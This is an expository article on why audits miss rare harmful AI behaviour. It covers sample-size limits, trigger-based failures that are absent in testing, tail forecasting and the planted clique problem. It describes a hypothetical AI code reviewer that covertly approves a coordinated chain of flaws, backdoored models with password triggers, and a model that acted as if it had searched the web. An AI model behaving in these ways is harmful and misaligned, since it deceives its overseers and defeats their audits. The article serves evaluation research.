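# Computational-statistical gaps in detecting rare harmful AI behaviour

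## Three reasons an audit misses a failure that exists

A computational-statistical gap exists when data contain enough information to reveal a hidden pattern, but no known algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. The idea comes from the study of random networks and high-dimensional statistics. It matters for AI safety because auditors look for harmful behaviour in data such as transcripts, logs and model weights, and often want to conclude that there is none if they don't find any. That conclusion can be wrong for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

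An audit for rare failures is a limited examination of an AI system, through its outputs, logs or weights, to learn whether it has harmful behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance about them. The technical examination is one part of that process. Most outside evaluators at present have black-box access, which lets them send queries and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activations. With either kind of access, the auditor has a fixed budget of queries, computation, money or time, and Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with the level of assurance.

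Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs on which a system behaves harmfully. Finding one such input shows that the failure can happen but, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, not how often it does. The failure rate, written ε, measures this frequency as the probability that one input drawn from a stated distribution produces the harmful behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that an observed harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

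In a hypothetical example, a company runs an AI code reviewer, which reads proposed software changes and either approves them or asks for corrections. The company has logs of one million sessions, and in 200 of them the reviewer let through a flaw that was part of a single scheme. Each flaw looks like an ordinary oversight, such as a missing input check or a slightly too broad permission, and the logs contain thousands of innocent oversights that look the same. But someone who knew about all 200 flaws could chain them together to get into the company's systems. The failure rate over the logged sessions is ε = 0.0002, or one session in 5,000.

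### Too few draws, untouched inputs, costly extraction

If an auditor reads 1,000 sessions chosen at random, there is about an 82 percent chance that the sample will include none of the 200 sessions that contain the failure. No analysis of the sample can then find it. An auditor can also miss a failure when testing a single query, because a language model draws its answer at random and may respond well 99 times and badly the hundredth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that models tuned to follow instructions gave harmful answers to many queries when the same query was sampled repeatedly, with no attempt to trick the model. Auditors can calculate how many draws they need with straightforward statistics, but in practice they often use too few. Kaur examined eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude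 too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Drawing more samples does not help an auditor find a failure that lies outside the inputs being sampled. Suppose the reviewer approves any change that touches one particular encryption library and has comments in Portuguese, but no customer has ever submitted such a change. The model has the failure, but it appears in none of the million sessions, and another million from the same customers would probably not contain it either. The auditor needs to try different queries, which is the reason for red-teaming. However, *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing searches over prompts as heuristic and ad hoc, with no systematic guarantee that they cover the space of possible failures.

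Kaur's analysis explains why repeating the wrong queries does not help. A testing procedure has some chance of eliciting harm if the model is dangerous, and some chance of doing so if the model is acceptable. A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that these two chances differ. If they are equal, a clean result is no evidence of safety, however many times the test is repeated. This is the case for the encryption failure when the procedure never involves the encryption library.

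An auditor with the complete log of a million sessions still has to find the group of 200 that shows the failure, and there are roughly $10^{825}$ ways to choose 200 sessions from a million. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an everyday example of this kind of search, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, given the full list of who is friends with whom. The list contains all the information needed, but nobody knows a method that works in general and is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

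An auditor with access to a model's weights can also have enough information to identify a failure that no query has triggered, yet lack the computation to find it. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible input, including whether some input makes a reviewer model approve anything. But checking every input is infeasible, since even prompts of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 number about $10^{94}$.

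A search can be easy even when it has a huge number of candidates. A million numbers have more than $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible orderings, but a laptop can sort them in about a second without checking each one. The difficulty of a search depends on whether it has a shortcut like this, and stating that precisely requires some terminology.

### Null and planted data

Theorists compare two distributions that could have produced the data. The null distribution has no hidden structure, and the planted distribution is the null with hidden structure added. For example, the null could be 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the planted version could be the same tosses with 600 chosen at random and all set to heads.

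Detection means deciding which of the two descriptions a data set came from. It is easy in the coin example, because fair tosses give about 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50, while the planted version gives about 5,300, which is six standard deviations higher. Recovery means identifying which records belong to the hidden structure. No method can do this reliably in the coin example, because a planted head looks like any other, and a guess that a particular head was planted is right only about one time in nine. An auditor of the code reviewer has to determine whether the log contains a coordinated group and also identify the 200 sessions in it. In the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, Wein (2025) warns against conflating detection and recovery, because in some problems detection is possible at signal levels where recovery is not.

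A detection test can err by missing a planted structure or by reporting one in pure noise. Wein calls detection "strong" if the sum of the probabilities of these two errors approaches zero as the problem size grows, and "weak" if the test only keeps a fixed advantage over guessing.

If someone plants 20 heads among the 10,000 tosses, the expected number of heads rises by only ten, a fifth of a standard deviation, and no test can reliably detect the change. Detection becomes reliable when the planted heads number in the low hundreds. That point is the statistical threshold, the smallest signal that any method, however slow, can detect. The computational threshold is the smallest signal that known polynomial-time methods can detect. The two thresholds are the same for the coins because counting heads is both the best possible test and a fast one.

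"Polynomial time" means the running time grows like a fixed power of the input size $n$. Comparing every record with every other takes about $n^2$ steps, so doubling the number of records quadruples the work. Quasi-polynomial time grows like $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$, so the exponent also grows with $n$. For 16 records, $n^2$ is 256 and $n^{\log_2 n}$ is 65,536, and a computer can do either number of steps almost instantly. For $2^{20}$ records, just over a million, $n^2$ is about $10^{12}$ and $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{120}$. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, the first would take about a microsecond and the second about $10^{102}$ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

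When the statistical and computational thresholds differ, the signals between them make up the computational-statistical gap. The standard example is planted clique, the problem of finding a small group of mutually linked points (a clique) hidden in a network where a coin toss decided every other link. With a million points, the statistical threshold is a clique of about 40, while the known fast methods need one on the order of 1,000. A clique of 200 falls between those figures, although slower polynomial-time algorithms can lower the upper figure to a fraction of its value, and that fraction shrinks as they use more computation.

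Below a statistical threshold, success is provably impossible for any method. A computational threshold marks the limit of the best known algorithms, so a better algorithm would lower it. Wein notes that an outright proof that no polynomial-time method exists would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Trusted assumptions about hardness are sometimes disproved. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long it takes to find a solution to a logical formula, is false, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hardness of planted clique is a separate conjecture, but it could also be false.

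The first signs of the gap came from computer science in the 1990s. Mark Jerrum showed in 1992 that the Metropolis process, a form of randomised local search, fails on planted cliques much smaller than the square root of $n$. *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019) lists this among several such barriers. In 1995 Luděk Kučera observed that somewhat above that size the problem becomes almost trivial, because the members of the clique are the points with the most links. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) still counts his method among the basic ones. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet brought the idea into statistics in 2013. They studied sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few of many measured variables. They gave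 a reduction, which is a fast translation of planted clique into their problem, so any fast solution to their problem would also solve planted clique quickly. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) credits that result with starting the intense research that followed.

### One record or many

Whether any of this can happen to an auditor with a complete log depends first on how many records the auditor needs to recognise the failure.

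Some failures are individually recognisable, meaning that a competent reader can judge them from one record alone. If the code reviewer had approved a change that sends customers' passwords to an outside address, the session log would show it. The auditor can therefore have an automated reader check every session. At a cent per session, reading the million sessions costs 10,000 dollars, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of sessions. A reader that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sessions will produce about 10,000 false alarms alongside the 200 real cases, but a slower and more careful reader can check the flagged sessions at a small additional cost. An audit can still miss a failure of this kind because it is absent from the data or because nobody has paid to read the log that contains it, but not because it is computationally hard to find in stored data, as a planted clique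 is.

The 200 flaws in the running example are jointly recognisable, meaning that they become visible only when the auditor compares many records. The number of records that must be compared together makes a large difference. If two flawed sessions side by side were enough to reveal the scheme, the auditor could compare all pairs. There are about 500 billion pairs, which would cost five billion dollars at a cent each, so each comparison would have to be far cheaper than a careful reading. Still, the number of comparisons grows only as the square of the number of sessions in the log, or as the cube if three sessions are needed.

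Planted clique is a worse case, in which chance could explain any small group of records. Any two members of the clique share a link, but so do half of all unrelated pairs. A random network of a million points also contains many groups of ten that are all linked to one another, and even some groups of about thirty. If the reviewer's log were like this, any handful of the 200 flaws could be a coincidence. The auditor would have to find about 40 of the right sessions, from about $10^{192}$ possible groups of 40, before coincidence stopped being a good explanation.

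Many jointly recognisable failures are still easy to find. If the 200 flawed changes had all come from one contractor's account, no single session would look suspicious, but sorting the oversights by account and counting them would expose the group in seconds. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) covers several kinds of hidden structure other than cliques that have no gap, because polynomial-time tests do essentially as well as any test could. For cliques, an exhaustive scan succeeds at sizes where the paper's central conjecture rules out every fast test. An auditor therefore has to ask what kind of pattern the records would form and whether a simple count would reveal it.

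Collecting a longer log will not necessarily close the gap. Wein observes that gaps tend not to appear in the classical statistical setting, where a few unknowns stay fixed and estimates become more accurate as the sample grows. They appear where the number of unknowns grows with the data. If the task is to identify which sessions belong to the scheme, the unknowns grow with the log, because the reviewer must also determine whether each additional session belongs.

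## How much testing it takes to see a rare failure at all

Suppose a failure is individually recognisable, and an auditor draws inputs independently from a distribution on which the failure rate is ε. Each draw misses the failure with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that all m draws miss it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

To push this chance down to some small number η, the auditor needs about

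$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

draws. The first failure turns up after 1/ε draws on average, but an auditor who stops there still has a 37 percent chance of having seen nothing. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the auditor needs three times as many draws as the average wait. At the code reviewer's rate of one session in 5,000, that comes to about 15,000 sessions. A faster computer does not lower this number.

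The rule of three is the same calculation run backwards. After n clean trials, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean run would have happened less than 5 percent of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand formalised the rule in a 1983 medical article titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Doctors use it to estimate how common a complication could be when they have not yet seen a case. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in reliability engineering. When a part has never failed, the usual estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero, which doesn't help anyone plan for a failure. The rule gives only an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026)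 points out that with no harmful samples, the lower limit of the exact confidence interval is zero.

If a model fails once in ten million uses, a billion uses will produce about 100 failures. An auditor who runs 100,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one failure, and would need 30 million tests for a 95 percent chance. In one of the largest published exercises of this kind, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and expected to detect a new misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003 percent, which is 300 times the rate in this example. For rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)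 calls plain sampling computationally infeasible. The obstacle there is the compute needed to run the model billions of times, not a computational-statistical gap.

### What a clean result is worth

A confidence limit does not tell an auditor how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur works this out by comparing two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate $p$ and an acceptable rate half as large. A clean run of n independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

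$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

Take a benchmark of 520 prompts and an auditor who starts at even odds. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean run brings the probability of the elevated rate down from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it only comes down to 44 percent. The number of clean trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p, as Kaur's figures show:

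| What the clean run should achieve | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have under a 5% chance of occurring at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that one result can produce on a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that the rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Rescoring the same results does not raise the ceiling for a given harm rate. However, a stricter judge that also counts borderline responses as harmful raises the harm rate, which can make a category detectable again.

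With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 10,000, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the clean run is the stronger evidence, and a single failure favours the lower rate because about five would be expected at the elevated rate.

The eight suites in Kaur's audit contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would be unlikely to complete them without a harmful output. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a model would produce no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts 59 percent of the time, and none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73 percent of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Detecting a drop in harm rate from 1 percent to half a percent with 80 percent reliability requires about 3,700 prompts per model, and the suites would detect it only 15 to 59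 percent of the time. Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of items from each suite, so the audit assesses only sample size. Two of the suites do not try to elicit harm, since XSTest measures needless refusals and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat every prompt as an independent trial and benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts give roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four failures among 328 prompts, with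 five responses sampled per prompt. It does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

A test run with no failures also bounds the failure rate only for the distribution the test inputs came from. Williams and colleagues used a very large sample of realistic conversations and still underestimated the rate of one misbehaviour by a factor of 21. The new model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but in deployment it happened in 35. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one.

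### When testing and deployment differ

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves theorems about this problem for a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on a set of trigger inputs. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between trigger inputs and the rest. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but is sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

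A passive auditor draws m test inputs at random and estimates the average harm in deployment. Whatever method the auditor uses, the expected error, on either the safe model or the unsafe one, is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the $m$ test inputs contains a trigger, and the two models give the same responses. Their deployment risks differ by at least $\delta L$, so any estimate is wrong by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them, and the auditor has only an even chance of favouring the right model. The expected error is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m \delta L/4$. Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but a fifth of deployment inputs, and $L$ is 1. After 10,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 0.045, when the risk added by the triggers is either zero or 0.2.

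An adaptive auditor, such as a red-teamer, chooses each query in light of the earlier responses. Srivastava constructs a case in which this gains nothing. A hash function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and inputs with a number below ε are triggers. The hash comes at random from a family in which the numbers of any m inputs are independent of one another. After 500 misses, the next query therefore has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, whether it resembles the earlier queries or differs from all of them. The auditor hits a trigger within m queries with probability at most mε, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

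$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This guarantee is far weaker than the passive one, because it has ε where the passive one has δ. With the numbers above, it ensures an error of only about two in a million. The hash spreads triggers as thinly over deployment inputs as over test inputs, so on average the failure is equally rare in both. Srivastava concludes that, in this setting, a deployment rate far above the test rate is "a computational phenomenon" and not an information-theoretic one. A separate theorem obtains such a rate by protecting the triggers with cryptography.

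That conclusion depends on the deployment inputs being unrelated to where the hash puts the triggers. If some users know a secret password that sets off the failure, triggers can be common in deployment and practically absent from tests, even without cryptography. Unlimited computing power would not help an auditor who can only send queries, because it does not make a long random password easier to guess. Limited computing power is an obstacle only for an auditor who also has the weights.

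For white-box access, Srivastava considers a probe, a classifier that inspects the model and reports whether the switch is on for a given input. The probe's quality γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. To estimate deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$ with probability 1 − η, Srivastava's bound asks for

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

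samples from deployment, and as many from the test distribution. The trigger rate ε does not appear, which makes a probe attractive for a failure that is common in deployment and nearly absent from tests. It does much less for a failure that is rare in both. To pin down a risk of one in 5,000 to within half its value, with γ = 0.8 and 95 percent confidence, the formula asks for about 15 billion samples, when 15,000 direct draws would probably turn up a case.

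The derivation also contains an error. Its correction of the measured losses for the probe's mistakes does not work in general. For example, if trigger and ordinary inputs cause the same loss, a probe with a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.7 gives a "corrected" trigger loss that is a third too high. The part of the argument that estimates how often triggers occur is sound, and it also needs samples in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2)$, so the general form of the bound is more trustworthy than its constant.

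### Are real failures that structureless?

Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training scatters triggers like hash values. The paper lists several defences against planted triggers that work because those triggers have structure. For example, some of the triggers form clusters in the model's activations, and some stop working after a small change to the input.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of structure that an auditor can use through queries alone. Its method, RareTrap, searches for prompts that make a model generate an enormous amount of text, which is costly for whoever runs the model. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest responses, which sets a length cutoff. It then makes 900 variations on those prompts, rejecting any whose response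 falls below the cutoff, and repeats the process with a higher cutoff until it reaches the target length. Because each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, RareTrap estimates the probability of reaching the target length as 0.1 raised to the number of completed rounds, multiplied by the fraction of the last set that reaches the target.

On Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, RareTrap's cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then the target of 20,000. The run took 3,700 queries and gave an estimated probability of reaching the target of about 3.4 in 10,000. The same number of independent draws would produce about one such response on average, whereas about a third of RareTrap's final set of 1,000 reached the target. Finding responses ten times rarer takes RareTrap another 900 queries, while plain sampling would need ten times as many as before.

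The search works because length comes in degrees. A prompt that draws out 2,000 tokens is a better starting point for reaching 20,000 than a random prompt, whereas a near miss on a hash trigger doesn't help find the trigger. Kaur names adaptive testing, where the amount of testing needed grows more slowly than 1/p, as the finding that would move the limit on what an evaluation can certify. RareTrap seems to achieve this for failures that vary in severity. If such a search finds nothing, that is evidence only against failures that can be approached by degrees.

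Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against direct sampling in four configurations, and do not vouch for probabilities much smaller than the ones they checked. Their prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, generated with the help of a second language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates a hundredfold. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see the failure.

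*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that steers a model's activations to create an unsafe version that stays close to the original. The method collects harmful answers from the unsafe version, where they are common, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give them. This can work only if harmful answers are related to other structure inside the model.

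### Forecasting from near misses

An auditor who has seen no failures can still measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled for that query shows the harmful behaviour. From a small evaluation set, it forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of deployment queries.

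The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For a broad class of distributions, the fraction S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ shrinks exponentially at the top end, so that

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest evaluation scores and extend it to the point where S = 1/n. Suppose that among 1,000 evaluation queries, one in 100 scores above −2.0 (a probability of 0.06 percent) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5 (1.1 percent). Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the highest expected score, so one query in 100,000 should score above −0.5 (19 percent). A model that looked safe on every evaluation query would therefore be expected to receive a query in deployment that produces the harmful behaviour about one time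 in five.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. For 10,000 deployment queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores.

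Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times per query, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 100,000 tests to a billion uses would take four. The forecast doesn't require an observed failure, but even without a shift in the distribution, it fails if the most dangerous queries belong to a rare kind missing from the evaluation set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) constructs a case in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32 percent of the prompts are specially optimised attacks.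 An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the fitted line describes only the milder prompts. A deployment set of 891 prompts has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. These percentages again come from $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, with ε now standing for the frequency of a *kind* of input.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found the problem with real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. To fix this, they propose fine-tuning the model until its worst scores fall on the line, which cut the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk.

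None of these methods would expose the code reviewer's 200 flaws. An auditor could score each session by how serious its oversight is and forecast the worst score in the next hundred million sessions, but the sessions containing the 200 flaws would all have ordinary scores. A random sample of 15,000 sessions would contain about three of the flaws, far too few to show that they fit together.

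## The planted clique problem and its three regimes

The complete log contains all 200 flaws, and an auditor who has it can treat the search for them as a planted clique problem. Each node in the network is a session, and two sessions are linked if their oversights would be useful to the same attacker. Modelling the links between real oversights as coin tosses is a drastic simplification, but it makes exact calculation possible.

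The null distribution is the random graph $G(n,1/2)$, in which each pair of the $n$ points is linked independently with probability 1/2. In the planted distribution, $k$ points of such a graph are chosen at random and the missing links among them are added to form a clique. About half of the clique's links are added this way. At one bit per pair, a graph with a million points fits in 63 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle.

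### The largest clique that chance produces

The statistical threshold comes from counting. The expected number of cliques of size $k$ in the null graph is

$$E_k = \binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of groups of $k$ points, and the power of two is the chance that all $k(k-1)/2$ coin tosses within one group produce links. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ members multiplies the number of groups by about $n/k$, but the new member must link to all $k$ existing ones, which halves the chance $k$ times. With a million points, the expected number of cliques rises until $k = 16$, where it is about $4 \times 10^{46}$, and then falls. It is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ for cliques of 30, 130 for cliques of 33, and less than 0.0005 for cliques of 34. The largest clique that chance produces therefore almost certainly has 33 members.

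Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026), in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, give the general version of this argument. Since $\binom{n}{k}$ is at most $(en/k)^k$,

$$E_k \le \left(\frac{en}{k}\,2^{-(k-1)/2}\right)^k,$$

and this vanishes as $n$ grows if $k$ is even slightly larger than $2\log_2 n$. For a million points, $2\log_2 n$ is about 40. Rácz and Schiffer (2020), in *Finding a planted clique by adaptive probing*, quote a sharper formula for the largest chance clique, $2\log_2 n - 2\log_2\log_2 n + 2\log_2 e - 1$, which gives 33.1. The usual figure of 40 is the leading term only.

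No amount of computation can identify a planted clique of 25, because about $3 \times 10^{34}$ cliques of that size occur by chance. The probability that chance produces even one clique of 40 is below $10^{-42}$, so anyone who found one would know it had been planted.

### Counting links

The simplest fast test counts all the links in the network. A planted clique adds about $k^2/4$ links, while the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $0.35n$. For $k = 1{,}000$, the clique adds 0.7 standard deviations, which makes the count useful but not reliable. For $k = 200$, it adds 0.03 standard deviations, and the test is right 50.6 percent of the time. In *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) prove that essentially no fast test does better when the clique is smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ by a factor of some fixed power of $n$. Their proof assumes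 the planted clique conjecture, which states that no polynomial-time method can reliably detect cliques of that size.

Counting each point's links separately is more informative. An ordinary point has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2 = 500$. Membership of the clique adds about $k/2$. A member of a clique of 200 has about 100 extra links, a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too few to stand out among a million points. The $k$ highest counts belong exactly to the members only if the lowest count among members exceeds the highest among outsiders. The highest of a million outsiders is typically about 4.8 standard deviations above average, and the lowest member of a large clique is almost four below the average for members. The extra links have to cover both deviations, so the clique needs about 8,600 members. In general, the method needs a clique size that is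 a constant multiple of $\sqrt{n\log n}$, where the logarithm comes from the extreme values among $n$ points.

### The spectral method

Counting links treats each point separately. The spectral method uses the whole pattern of links at once, which removes the logarithmic factor from the required clique size.

A table with a row and a column for each point can represent the network, with +1 where two points share a link and −1 where they do not. Each point gets a weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The score of a set of weights is the sum, over all table entries, of the entry times the weights of its two points. Weights that are equal on the $k$ members of a clique and zero elsewhere score $k-1$, because every entry between two members is +1. The highest possible score is the table's largest eigenvalue, and a computer can find both this score and the weights that achieve it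 in polynomial time.

In a purely random table, the largest eigenvalue is about $2\sqrt{n}$, or 2,000 here, because with a million weights to adjust, some choice will fit the noise that well. If $k$ is larger than $\sqrt{n}$, the best weights favour the clique's members and give an eigenvalue of about $k + n/k$. A clique of 2,000 therefore raises the largest eigenvalue from 2,000 to about 2,500, which is easy to detect. The two values are equal at $k = \sqrt{n}$, and for smaller cliques the largest eigenvalue stays at about $2\sqrt{n}$. Deshpande and Montanari (2013), in *Finding Hidden Cliques of Size $\sqrt{N/e}$ in Nearly Linear Time*, note that spectral methods fail on cliques smaller than $\sqrt{n}$.

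Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov introduced the method in *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph*, using a table with 0 instead of −1 for a missing link. The table's largest eigenvalue is about $n/2$, and its eigenvector has nearly equal weights on all the points, as Feige (2021) explains in *Finding a semi-randomly hidden clique*. That eigenvector shows only that half the links are present, so Alon and colleagues use the second eigenvector. They take the $k$ points with the largest weights in it and return every point linked to at least three quarters of them. Clique members are linked to nearly all of those $k$ points, while other points are linked to about half.

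Later algorithms lowered the constant in front of $\sqrt{n}$. *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability* (2010) filters the network repeatedly, so that the clique makes up a larger share of what remains each time. Deshpande and Montanari use message passing, which estimates how likely each point is to be in the clique and repeatedly revises each estimate using the others. Kunisky and Mao count small patterns of links. Each occurrence of a pattern counts as +1 if the number of missing links in it is even and −1 if it is odd. Occurrences in random parts of the network cancel on average, while those inside the clique all count as +1. Counting tree-shaped patterns, which contain no loops, matches the message-passing threshold, and allowing a limited kind of loop lowers the threshold to about a third of $\sqrt{n}$.

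| Method | Smallest clique | At n = 1,000,000 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest link counts | multiple of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ | about 8,600 | $n^2$ |
| Repeated filtering | $1.261\sqrt{n}$ | 1,261 | $n^2$ |
| Largest eigenvalue (detection only) | $\sqrt{n}$ | 1,000 | $n^3$ or less |
| Message passing | $\sqrt{n/e}$ | 607 | $n^2\log n$ |
| Pattern counts with some loops | $0.332\sqrt{n}$ | 332 | about $n^{2.37}$ |
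| Exhaustive search | $2\log_2 n$ | 34 to 40 | $n^{O(\log n)}$ |

Every fast method in the table assumes that coin tosses decided the rest of the network. An adversary who could rearrange the links among the outsiders could give thousands of them higher counts than any member, so the highest counts would point to the wrong group. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that copes with such an adversary once $k$ reaches $\sqrt{n\log n}$, roughly 4,000 here. An adversary can also choose how to plant the clique. Assuming the planted clique conjecture, Nagda and Raghavendra construct a way of planting it that removes even the small clue in the total number of links, so that no fast test can beat guessing by as much as $1/n^{100}$, or by any other fixed power of $1/n$.

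### Exhaustive search

An exhaustive search can skip most of the $10^{165}$ groups of 34 points by building cliques one point at a time. It starts from one point, adds a second linked to it, then a third linked to both, and gives up on a group as soon as no further point fits. Such a search visits only cliques, but a random network of a million points contains about $10^{47}$ of them. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, visiting them all would take more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe.

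The running time is quasi-polynomial because cliques that arise by chance have at most about $2\log_2 n$ members. To detect a planted clique, a search therefore only needs to check groups of about that size, and there are at most $n^{O(\log n)}$ of them. If cliques of $n/10$ points could arise by chance, the search would take exponential time.

### Buying sensitivity with guesses

A clique of 200 vertices is far larger than chance produces, but it is below the threshold of every fast method in the table. An auditor can still find it by combining a fast method with limited guessing, as Alon and colleagues observed.

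Suppose the auditor correctly guesses one clique member and discards every point not linked to it. The other 199 members stay, because each is linked to the guessed one, but only about half the outsiders do. The clique is now almost the same size in a network about half as large, so the spectral threshold falls from $\sqrt{n}$ to about $\sqrt{n/2}$. After $s$ correct guesses, the auditor keeps only the roughly $n/2^s$ common neighbours of all $s$ points, and the threshold is about $\sqrt{n/2^s}$.

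| Correct guesses | Points left | Threshold | Members left | Possible sets of guesses | Random tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 707 | 199 | 1 million | 5,000 |
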